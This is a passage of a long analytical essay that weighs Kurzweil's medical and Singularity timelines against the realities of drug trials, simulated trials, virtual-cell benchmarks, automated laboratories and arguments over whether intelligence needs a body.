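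That result is promising, but it is uncertain because each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95 per cent intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these figures gives a difference between the groups of 119 millilitres, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 250. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

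BioWorld reported in July 2023 that Insilico was taking the drug into Phase II. Phase III began three years later, although each patient in Phase II had needed only 12 weeks of treatment. Most of that time must have gone on other things, such as finding patients, analysing results, raising money and getting permission. Insilico also saved time without AI by skipping Phase IIb in China, the larger trial that often comes between IIa and III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

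The Phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in mid-2028, so approval before 2029 is unlikely. Even if it is approved, rentosertib may have a "better than the Beatles" problem, in which a new drug has to improve on older ones that already work. *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, in Drug Discovery News, predicts that the two existing drugs will be hard to displace as their patents expire and they become cheaper.

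### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

One drug is little evidence about AI in general. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) searched the records of more than 100 companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs and vaccines that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that the team found 21 successes among the 24 that had completed Phase I, or about 87 per cent, and four among the ten that had completed Phase II.

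Biologists usually explain the difference by what the phases test. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, Phase I mainly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI has not yet clearly improved the choice of target.

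If these rates held and the later stages went as usual, about 22 per cent of AI-discovered drugs would get from Phase I to approval, almost twice Paul and colleagues' 12 per cent. But the samples are very small. Four successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 17 to 69 per cent, a range that includes both a disappointing rate and a doubling. Critics also argue that AI companies have mostly chosen well-understood targets and familiar chemistry, which would make safety problems less likely whoever designed the drug.

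Newer reports are inconclusive. The 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* finds that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others. In May 2026, Roland reported an early sign of a benefit for AI-supported projects, while success rates across the industry held steady.

There have also been clear failures. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach would not work well. DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules to be tested in people, did not continue past Phase I despite a good safety profile.

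Rentosertib is among the most advanced AI-designed drugs in late 2026, and the clearest example of one whose target was also found by AI. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug owned by the Japanese company Takeda, was further along by December 2025, when Takeda reported successful Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation of how molecules bind to a known target, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Zasocitinib supports the view that computers can design good molecules, but patients still had to take it for months before anyone knew it worked.

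### Longevity escape velocity

Ageing is harder to treat than lung disease, and treatments for it take much longer to test. According to *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025), the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" in 2004 for the point at which medicine keeps people from getting older. Kurzweil defines it as the point at which each calendar year adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy.

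Suppose someone has 20 years left to live and medicine gives back *g* years for every year that passes. Their remaining time shrinks by 1 − *g* each year, so they live another 20/(1 − *g*) years. Kurzweil puts today's gain at four months a year, which would give them 30 years. A gain of 0.9 years would give them 200, and with a gain of more than one year, their remaining time would grow. The arithmetic assumes that progress never slows, which is why people who are old now care so much about when the gains arrive.

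Kurzweil gave Science Friday a range of 2029 to 2035 for reaching escape velocity. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024), an extract from his book, he says the "most diligent and informed people" will reach it by around 2030. He expects AI-driven drugs to keep them alive until medical nanorobots arrive in the 2030s, and thinks people will have largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade.

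The drug pipeline makes the earlier date very hard to meet. Phase III trials and regulatory review together take four years, so a new treatment that reaches patients in 2030 by the usual route must enter Phase III in late 2026. A treatment that reaches them in 2035 would have to be ready for animal safety tests now and then pass every stage. Hetzner (2024), in *Only an AI breakthrough can help humans live longer, argues drug developer*, quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that no drug has been proven to lengthen human life. He presumably meant the lives of healthy people, since drugs for heart disease do prevent deaths.

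An existing drug could avoid this delay, because doctors can prescribe approved drugs for new purposes. Some people already take rapamycin, an older drug that prolongs the lives of mice. But Zhavoronkov said it had not been found to work in people. Friend reports that more than 80 per cent of treatments tested on animals fail in humans, and that mice do not have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's. He also writes that, after a single mutation had doubled a worm's lifespan, two researchers predicted in the 1990s that mammals' lifespans would at least double within five years.

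### Proof and its shortcuts

Researchers would quickly see the effect of a treatment that halved deaths, but the first successful treatments for ageing might reduce deaths by much less. Researchers would need to observe about 2,800 deaths to detect a 10 per cent fall reliably. If they recruited 20,000 people aged 70, with about 2 per cent dying each year at first, that would take roughly six years. With seven times as many volunteers, they could finish in about a year.

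The planned TAME trial would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. It could be more practical than a trial that counts only deaths because it would also count new cases of heart disease, cancer and dementia, which are more common. Its organisers have struggled for years to fund it, partly because nobody can make much money from an old generic drug. The FDA also doesn't classify ageing as a disease, so a company that wants approval has to show an effect on a condition the agency recognises.

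A surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about, could save far more time. Blood pressure, for example, stands in for the risk of a stroke. If a blood test could measure ageing accurately, a six-year trial might take six months, and researchers could test twelve treatments one after another in the time one takes now. An $81 million prize described by Friend uses a similar principle. To win, a team must make patients' muscles, brains and immune systems 20 years younger by 2030, but it need not show that the patients live longer.

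Surrogates can also mislead. In the late 1980s, American doctors tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks. Irregular heartbeats predicted death in these patients, but more than twice as many died on the drugs as on the placebo.

Measures of ageing may have the same problem. Friend reports that people with four organs that are "youthful" for their age are much less likely to develop kidney disease or arthritis, but that people with seven such organs have a greatly increased risk of diabetes and Parkinson's. To validate a marker of ageing, researchers need to check whether it responds to treatments that are known to change how long people live, and they have few such treatments for healthy people. They may therefore have to run long trials first, before a marker can shorten the trials of later treatments.

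### Trials for nanorobots in the brain

Kurzweil's Singularity also requires a device that links healthy brains to the cloud. Suppose its development followed a drug's schedule, with a year of animal tests, six and a half years of human trials and a year and a half of review. To win approval by 2045, its developers would need a working device ready to test in animals by 2036. If the last trial had to follow people for ten years, they would need it by mid-2028, before Kurzweil expects human-level AI.

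To fit the computing trend, the link would have to exist even earlier, by about 2032, so a nine-year schedule would have had to start in 2023. The first trial volunteers could have a link several years before approval, but that would not mean people in general had merged with AI.

The number of volunteers matters as well as the time. If researchers give the device to *n* people and nobody suffers serious harm, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 people with no serious injuries could therefore miss a risk of almost one in a thousand. If 100 million people then received the device, it might harm up to 100,000 of them.

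Research on existing brain implants has moved slowly. In 2023, BrainGate, an American project that lets paralysed people control computers with their thoughts, reported on 14 people who had received implants since 2004 and used them for a combined total of about 33 years. The safety results were encouraging, but they came from a small patch of electrodes in people who stood to gain a lot. Kurzweil's robots would have to travel through the blood vessels of the whole brain.

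Some features of his plan would make testing easier. Most of the growth in intelligence would take place in the cloud, so people would not need a new implant every time computers improved. Early users might also accept the risk of using a device after only a short trial. But nobody can start a trial until the device exists, and the estimates above hold only if the first design works. If the developers found a serious fault in Phase II and had to restart the human trials, they would lose another four years.

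### Delays that people could remove

Institutions cause much of the delay in testing medical ideas, and people could shorten it without any advance in biology. According to the economics site Econlib, Kurzweil underestimates the power of the FDA, which decides what evidence a company must provide. A doctor replied in the comments that a standard review takes only about ten months, and that without Phase II and III trials he would not know what dose to prescribe or whether a drug worked. Abolishing the review would therefore save less than a year, but changing the evidence the FDA requires could save much more.

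The Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster trials can be. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose in March. In July Moderna began a Phase III trial and recruited 30,000 people in about three months, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine slightly earlier, at the start of December.

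Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages they usually ran one after another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. These changes saved years. The speed also depended on earlier research into related viruses, which had taken years, and on the disease being so common that enough volunteers caught it within months to test the vaccines. Designing Moderna's vaccine took two of the roughly 340 days between the publication of the virus's genome and the vaccine's authorisation, so a perfect AI designer could have saved only those two days.

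Treatments can be tested just as fast. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid-19 patient nine days after researchers drafted the protocol, and within about three months it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The trial used short forms and existing hospital records. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* says the pandemic brought together flexible regulation, protocols agreed in advance and unusual amounts of money, and that the willingness to make such efforts faded as the emergency receded.

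Several reforms aim to keep some of that speed. In 2025, the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. The British government set a target of cutting trial set-up time from over 250 days to 150. Other proposals would let one Phase III trial suffice where the FDA has traditionally expected two, or let researchers drop a failing dose and move from Phase II to Phase III without stopping. The vouchers and the faster set-up would each save at most about a year, even if the set-up target applied to all three phases. Merging or dropping trials could save several years, but doctors would know less about a drug when they began to prescribe it.

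Rentosertib's trials give a rough idea of the minimum time testing takes. Patients took the drug for 12 weeks in Phase IIa and will take it for 52 in Phase III. With a few more months for the first volunteers and some animal tests, the unavoidable waiting comes to about two years. If AI made all the thinking instant, institutions removed every other delay, and the drug worked the first time, a drug like this could reach patients in about a seventh of the usual 13.5 years. Under these ideal conditions, the speedup would be close to the tenfold acceleration Amodei predicts for biology as a whole.

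Two years would not be enough to test a treatment whose effects appear slowly. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then mostly between 14 and 22 years old. More volunteers, faster recruitment and an instant review would not have made the cancers appear sooner. Only a laboratory model that predicted the effect in people could have warned doctors in time.

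## Whether simulation and automated laboratories can replace slow experiments

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that by the end of the 2020s biological simulators will produce some of the key data on a treatment's safety and effectiveness in hours, rather than the years that clinical trials take. He expects in silico trials, which test treatments on simulated patients or tissue, to replace human trials eventually. Ynetnews reports that he now puts longevity escape velocity at around 2032. New treatments could hardly get through ordinary trials by then, so his medical timetable depends heavily on simulation.

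### Kurzweil's case for simulated trials

In *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, another extract from the book, Kurzweil compares the search for a drug against a virus to looking for one key in a pile that would fill a swimming pool. A researcher might think of a few dozen promising molecules, but trillions could be relevant. Kurzweil cites a team at MIT that used AI in 2020 to assess 107 million compounds as antibiotics within hours and identified 23 candidates.

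Kurzweil expects simulation to advance from single proteins to cells, tissues and whole organs. A simulated trial could then include far more patients than a real one, with many more combinations of illnesses. In an article quoted in Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy manufacturing and medicine*, he points out that even a Phase III trial may not include anyone who matches a particular patient in genetics, lifestyle and other illnesses.

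Kurzweil admits that a simulation could wrongly show a harmful drug to be safe. He also expects political uncertainty and resistance from bureaucracies, though he thinks the technology will work well enough to overcome them. In the article that Econlib quotes, he says researchers need to do much more laboratory work before they can fill larger simulations with accurate data.

During the pandemic, Kurzweil (2020) predicted in *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time* that by the end of the decade scientists would be able to model all of biology and simulate treatments "without the need for human trials". In 2024 he was more cautious and forecast only some of the data by then.

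Searching trillions of molecules would help less than it might seem. By the simple version of Scannell and Bosley's formula, if the model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, going from ten thousand candidates to a trillion would raise the expected effect of the top-scoring one from 1.54 to about 2.8. Raising the correlation to 0.74 would achieve about the same with the original ten thousand.

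Adding simulated patients has a similar limit, because it reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Suppose a drug helps 10 per cent of patients, but the simulator omits something important and gives a figure of 15 per cent. In a simulated trial of 100 patients, chance would typically move the result by three or four percentage points. With a million patients, chance would hardly matter, but the result would still be five points too high.

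### Simulated trials in late 2026

Some companies already sell simulated trials. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates people who meet a trial's entry criteria and gives them a model of the drug. In July, the company sent Reuters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results were known. Five of the first six were correct, including one that a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, expected to earn billions, would fail.

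The simulator correctly predicted five of six trials, which is promising, but six trials are too few to show how good it is. The result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent. A forecaster who always predicted disappointing results would have got four of the six right.

BioinvestGPT wrongly predicted that pelacarsen, another Novartis drug, would succeed in a human trial. The drug lowers the level of a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, but it did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. After the trial revealed the error, BioinvestGPT's co-founder said the model had the mechanism wrong because it ignored inherited differences in the particle's size.

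Drug companies mostly use simulations to decide which trials to run. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth, which simulates trials, told Reuters that human trials will always be necessary, but that within a few years it may be unethical to expose patients to a trial that will probably fail. Cancelling such trials would save money, but a drug that passed the simulation would still have to go through trials of the usual length. Cancelling them would also hide some of the simulator's errors, because nobody would learn whether the rejected drugs worked. This matters most for diseases with few successful drugs to learn from. A Biogen executive said that only two biologic drugs (large molecules made in living cells) had won approval for lupus, so a program trained on past results might tend to predict failure.

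No AI-designed medicine had won approval by late 2026, according to Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug*. Mint cites an analysis of more than 100 AI-enabled drugs in which nearly 80 per cent passed early trials but only about 20 per cent passed mid-stage ones, a wider gap than Jayatunga and colleagues found. Insilico's Zhavoronkov volunteered for a trial of his company's pain pill, in which doctors drew his blood 32 times in less than a week to see how his body handled the drug. He told Mint that he no longer believed AI would transform drug trials.

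### Why AlphaFold worked

Kurzweil's best example of simulation replacing experiments is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2018 contest it accurately predicted the shapes of 25 of 43 proteins, while the runner-up managed three. A version released in 2021 came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for most proteins. Biologists had worked out about 180,000 structures, and AlphaFold soon predicted hundreds of millions more.

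The first AlphaFold learned from protein structures that people had measured, although Kurzweil writes that it "dispensed with established human knowledge". Biologists had been collecting these structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and a single one could take months or years of work. AlphaFold could replace many future experiments because scientists had already done so many similar ones.

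Protein folding also suits this approach unusually well. The task is always to predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which contains most of the information needed. Researchers can check a prediction against a newly measured structure that was not in the program's training data. A drug's effect in a person depends on much more, including the dose, the patient's genes and other medicines, and how long the treatment lasts. A large trial takes years and mostly answers one question about one drug, so there are nowhere near 180,000 comparable results for training a simulator of the human body.

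Simulation works better for narrow properties that laboratories can measure many times. Inductive (2026) describes a contest, which the company won, in which more than 270 participants predicted how strongly 750 compounds would block four enzymes that break down drugs. The organisers withheld the measurements until the end. Such predictions help chemists avoid dangerous interactions, because a drug that blocks one of these enzymes can make another build up in the body. Even here, Inductive's chief technology officer calls data the bottleneck, because collecting it takes weeks to months of expert laboratory work.

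### The circularity problem

Kelly's point that somebody has to test a simulation against the real thing is a particular problem for simulated drug trials. To learn whether a simulator can predict a drug's effects after ten years, researchers need data from people who have taken drugs for ten years, so they must run, or already have run, the slow trials that the simulator is meant to replace. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes a similar problem in drug design, where AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early trials, before it can produce good candidates.

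Researchers can partly test a simulator without running a new trial by giving it the design of a finished one, withholding the results and checking whether it predicts them. But if the simulator is built on language models, its training data may have included the results. Old trials also mostly cover old kinds of treatment, so good predictions for blood pressure pills would be weak evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of robots in the brain, which nobody has ever tested.

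Testing a simulator also requires many comparisons with experimental results, just as a safety trial requires many volunteers. The simulator would need about 300 correct predictions in a row before researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Simulators must be validated against the kind of experiments they are meant to replace, which delays their use but does not rule it out. Researchers can run many validation trials in parallel, and once they trust a simulator for one type of drug, they can use it for later drugs of that type. They could collect the evidence quickly for effects that appear within days, but for a treatment against ageing, validation alone could take longer than Kurzweil's timeline allows.

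### Virtual cells

Researchers need good simulations of a cell before they can simulate a body. A "virtual cell" is a computer model that predicts how a cell responds when somebody changes a gene or adds a drug. Most current models predict gene expression, which is roughly how active each gene is. Researchers train them on data from experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn different genes up or down in different cells, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each.

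In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large datasets before researchers adapt them to a particular task. One test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the remaining pairs.

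Their simplest serious rival was an additive model, which assumes that two genes have the same effects together as they do separately. Biologists measure gene activity on a logarithmic scale, where its prediction is

predicted activity = *y*ₐ + *y*ᵦ − *y*₀

Here *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are the activity of a third gene when only gene A or only gene B is activated, and *y*₀ is its activity in untreated cells. If activating gene A doubles the third gene's activity and activating gene B triples it, the model predicts a sixfold increase when both are activated.

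All seven deep-learning models made larger errors than the additive model, which uses no data on pairs. The additive model cannot predict interactions, where a pair's effect differs from the sum of the two individual effects. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible cases, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change.

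In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing genes that were not changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model trained on similar experiments in another type of cell, so experiments that changed genes were more useful for training than measurements of millions of undisturbed cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but *Systema*, which used ten, also found that simple averages did about as well as established methods.

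The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, tested virtual cells in a public competition in 2025. It changed the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and asked contestants to predict some of the results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model had a larger average error than a simple baseline, though the entries improved at identifying which genes had changed. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. The biotechnology company Turbine finished 15th with a regression model first described in 1970, according to its *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

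The competition also showed how hard it is to score a virtual cell. One measure was based on whether each prediction was closer to the correct experiment than to the others. Contestants found they could raise this score just by making all their predicted changes larger. Average error stopped affecting a model's rank once it was worse than the baseline's, so the leading teams had little reason to reduce it.

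Tests under harder conditions found the same weakness. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models and three baselines on cells unlike those in the training data. In cells from unfamiliar donors, the predicted changes in gene activity correlated strongly with the measured ones (above 0.9), but the predicted and measured lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped by only about 35 per cent. For unfamiliar drugs, two of the nine methods predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81 per cent of the affected genes, but they predicted changes less than a third of the true size, which could make a dangerous side effect look mild.

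*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 measures of accuracy. It found that no method could consistently predict responses in new types of cell, and that accuracy was lower when the new cells were less like the familiar ones. Foundation models also tended to underestimate the effect when two genetic changes reinforced each other. But the results depend on the measure, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some measures and describes the question as open.

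For its second competition, the Arc Institute used six new cell lines and gave contestants only measurements of the undisturbed cells. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) explains that scientists most need predictions for cells that are hard to experiment on, such as rare or diseased ones. In November, the gene-sequencing company Illumina announced that it had won with a model trained on an atlas of genetic experiments covering more than 200 cell lines. The win shows that Illumina's predictions were better than its competitors', but not that biologists could rely on them instead of an experiment.

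In August 2026, GenBio AI released a preview of a simulator that traces how a change in a cell's DNA affects its proteins and then the whole cell. The preview covered two cell lines, and in an early test the simulator reproduced how imatinib, an established leukaemia drug, works. Reproducing a known mechanism is easier than predicting an unknown one. David Baker, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of the company, said the company had not solved cell biology.

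Many people building virtual cells think the main shortage is data. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, announced a $500 million project in April and said an accurate model would need "orders of magnitude more data" than exists. By October the effort had grown to $1.8 billion, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026). The number of possible experiments is enormous because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, and each pair may act differently in each type of cell.

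This shortage of cell data is easier to fix than a shortage of long trials. Cells in a dish respond within hours or days, and a laboratory can study millions at once, so virtual cells could improve quickly as the data arrive. But Kurzweil's plan also requires simulated organs and bodies, and the important effects in real ones may take months or years to appear. The data for those models will take longer to collect, and more money will not shorten the wait as it can for cells.

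### What regulators already accept

Regulators accept simulations for some narrow questions. In 2008, the FDA agreed to let developers of insulin pump software test it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. The universities of Virginia and Padua had built the simulator and its 300 virtual patients from detailed measurements of how real people process sugar. Developers still had to test the pumps on patients afterwards.

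The FDA also accepts some simulated evidence about how one drug changes the level of another in the blood. When the agency approved the cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013, the prescribing information included simulated interactions with medicines the company had not tested alongside it. Europe's medicines regulator has endorsed a statistical method that predicts how each patient would do without the new treatment. The method lets researchers get an equally precise result from fewer volunteers, but they have to follow each one for just as long.

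The rules have changed most for animal tests. In 2022, the US Congress removed a long-standing requirement for them and allowed companies to submit evidence from human cells or computer models instead. In 2025, the FDA said it wanted animal studies to become the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Animal tests are easier to replace with simulation than human trials are, because animals predict human results poorly. But animal safety tests take only about one of the 13.5 years in Paul and colleagues' estimate.

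These cases arguably already satisfy Kurzweil's modest 2024 forecast, since simulations of drug interactions provide important safety data in hours. But the simulations don't show that a new drug works, and regulators still require human trials for that. His 2020 forecast of an end to human trials would require a far larger change by 2030. According to KSL, in autumn 2026 US regulators announced measures to speed up trials, and a federal health official said these might open a path for predictive AI.

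An Econlib reader who had worked with many biologists gave a reason to doubt Kurzweil's medical forecast apart from the FDA's rules. The reader argued that biologists had such incomplete models of any disease that they still had to try a drug to find out whether it helped. The tests of virtual cells support this argument. The FDA already allows computer models to replace some animal tests, but its approval cannot make those models accurate.

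### What an automated laboratory speeds up

If simulators need more data, robots could help collect it. In an automated laboratory, software proposes an experiment, robots carry it out and measure the result, and the software uses that result to choose the next one. People may still supply materials and repair machines, but they no longer need to plan every experiment.

Suppose a biologist wants to find the mixture of nutrients that makes some cells grow best, and the cells take two days to respond. The invented figures below show which parts of the experimental cycle automation can shorten.

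| Step | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the next mixtures | 2 days | minutes |
| Prepare the cells | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Wait for the cells to respond | 2 days | 2 days |
| Measure the result | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Update the plan | 1 day | minutes |
| Whole round | 7 days | about 2.2 days |

Ten rounds would take 22 days instead of 70. A hundred times as many robots could test a hundred times as many mixtures in each round, but ten rounds would still take 22 days. Automation thus allows many more experiments and removes the delays between them, but each biological step takes as long as before. The project would finish sooner if the extra results let the software find the best mixture in fewer rounds.

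Running experiments in parallel can still save an enormous amount of time when none depends on another's results. In January 2026, Tahoe Therapeutics announced a plan with the Arc Institute and Biohub to measure 225,000 combinations of drugs and patients' cells, using more than 120 million cells. Measuring one combination a day would take over 600 years.

Materials science provided an early and controversial test of a complete loop. Kurzweil had praised GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, for increasing the number of known stable inorganic compounds from about 20,000 to 421,000. These were mostly predictions, and somebody still had to make the materials. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and examined the products with X-rays. Software chose the recipes and revised those that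 failed. The team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials, all of them supposedly new, in 17 days. It made six of the 41 only after revising its recipes.

Other chemists soon disputed the result. A group including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, they thought the software had mistaken a known compound with a disordered arrangement of atoms for a new, ordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that people could analyse the samples better but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did make materials quickly, but the dispute showed that a fast laboratory also needs reliable measurements, because its software uses the last result to choose the next experiment.

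In a 2026 project with a more easily measured goal, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory and asked the model to reduce the cost of making a protein. The laboratory used cell-free synthesis, which runs cells' protein-making machinery in a test tube instead of growing living cells to make the protein. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures. The companies reported in February that the cost had fallen by about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 a gram.

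That is roughly 6,000 mixtures per round. A scientist testing 100 mixtures at a time would need 360 rounds to match the total, though a good scientist might not need to test so many. The project tested one fluorescent protein in one cell-free system, and people still prepared and loaded the materials. It is good evidence that AI can improve a process when experiments are cheap and quick and their results are easy to measure, but tests of a drug for Alzheimer's disease are expensive and slow, and their results are hard to measure.

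A better method can also sometimes shorten the experiment itself. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described an automated chemistry laboratory in which liquids flow through narrow channels. Earlier systems had to wait for each reaction to settle, which could take up to an hour. The new system varied the mixture continuously and took a measurement every half second, so it collected at least ten times as much data. Loosemore expected cleverer experimenters to make this kind of improvement. It was possible because the chemistry did not require the wait, but a trial that measures a drug's effects over ten years must still run for ten years.

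### AI's help at the bench

Most laboratories still depend on people to carry out experiments, so it also matters whether AI can make people better at them. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices, who spent up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks related to virology. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also ask chatbots for help. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the chatbot group and 6.6 per cent of the others achieved, or about four people and five people respectively.

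The difference was not statistically significant, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, though this could also be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The chatbots dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. Still, the trial suggests that written instructions, however good, do not quickly replace practice at handling cells and equipment.

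In a dispute in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A Copenhagen group then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times*. Claude may still have contributed an important idea. But if the group's account is right, the time Claude spent on the problem understates how long the discovery took, because it leaves out four years of other people's research.

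## Bodies, robots and factories

Few of the novices in the virology trial finished their tasks, although they could look up all the written instructions they wanted. Many critics think AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because it learns mostly from text and has no body. Their objection combines three separate claims:

- A mind needs a body to become intelligent.
- An AI system needs contact with the world to keep improving.
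- An intelligence needs hands and factories to change anything.

The claims challenge different parts of Kurzweil's timeline. If a mind needed a body, human-level AI might not arrive by 2029. If AI needed contact with the world to improve, it might reach human level on time and then advance slowly. An AI that needed neither would still depend on people or robots to build whatever it designed, including the chips for its successors.

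### Whether a mind needs a body

Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a sure way to build an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let the result "roam the countryside". He thought this was too hard with the technology of his day. Later researchers doubted that a computer could know what its words meant if it had never seen or touched anything, a difficulty they called the symbol grounding problem.

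The roboticist Rodney Brooks has worked on embodied intelligence for about forty years. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) repeats a distinction he first drew in 1991. A robot is "situated" if it responds to the world around it here and now, instead of to an abstract description. It is "embodied" if it has a body and senses the effects of its own actions. A talking robot head that reacts to a person's expressions is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning after someone throws it into the air is embodied but not situated. Brooks thinks a robot that works among people has to be both.

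In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later created the ARC-AGI puzzles, used a similar argument against the intelligence explosion. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his essay at length and gives the answers of Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute. Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialised. A human brain expects a body with hands and a moving head, and he doubted that it could learn to operate an octopus's body. He added that children who grow up without human contact never develop ordinary human intelligence. He concluded that improving a brain without changing its body and surroundings would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't make the whole factory more productive.

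Chollet also thought that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He argued that if intelligence depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world. He expected AI to come from civilisation as a whole and to improve at civilisation's pace, because other parts of the system would slow any part that improved faster than the rest.

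Yudkowsky replied that some minds can handle a far wider range of problems than others, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not. He used coin-tossing to show how a general learner works. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is perfect for one biased coin and wrong for nearly every other. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion and, after *M* heads and *N* tails, predicts

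probability of heads = (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives about a 67 per cent chance of heads. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it comes close to the right figure for any coin. Yudkowsky concluded that a general learner needs some experience of each new problem, but not necessarily much.

How long that takes depends on the problem. A couple of hundred tosses take a few minutes, but if each took a year, applying Laplace's rule would take two centuries. Yudkowsky's best example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, avoided such a wait by playing 4.9 million games of the board game Go against itself in three days. At an hour each, those games would take a person more than 550 years. It taught itself without studying human games and became far better than any person. This was possible because Go's rules are exact, so a game inside a computer is as good as a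 game on a board.

Chollet also claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times faster but still used ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that speedup would require thinking to take up about 98 per cent of research time. That seems too high for a field that relies on experiments, unless the researchers learned to get by with smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected.

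Language models have since settled part of the dispute in Yudkowsky's favour. A machine evidently doesn't need a body of its own to acquire a great deal of intelligence. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, Brooks acknowledged that language models had become fluent without any direct experience of the world, and that this had surprised most researchers, including him. A year later the models had reached expert level in much of mathematics and programming.

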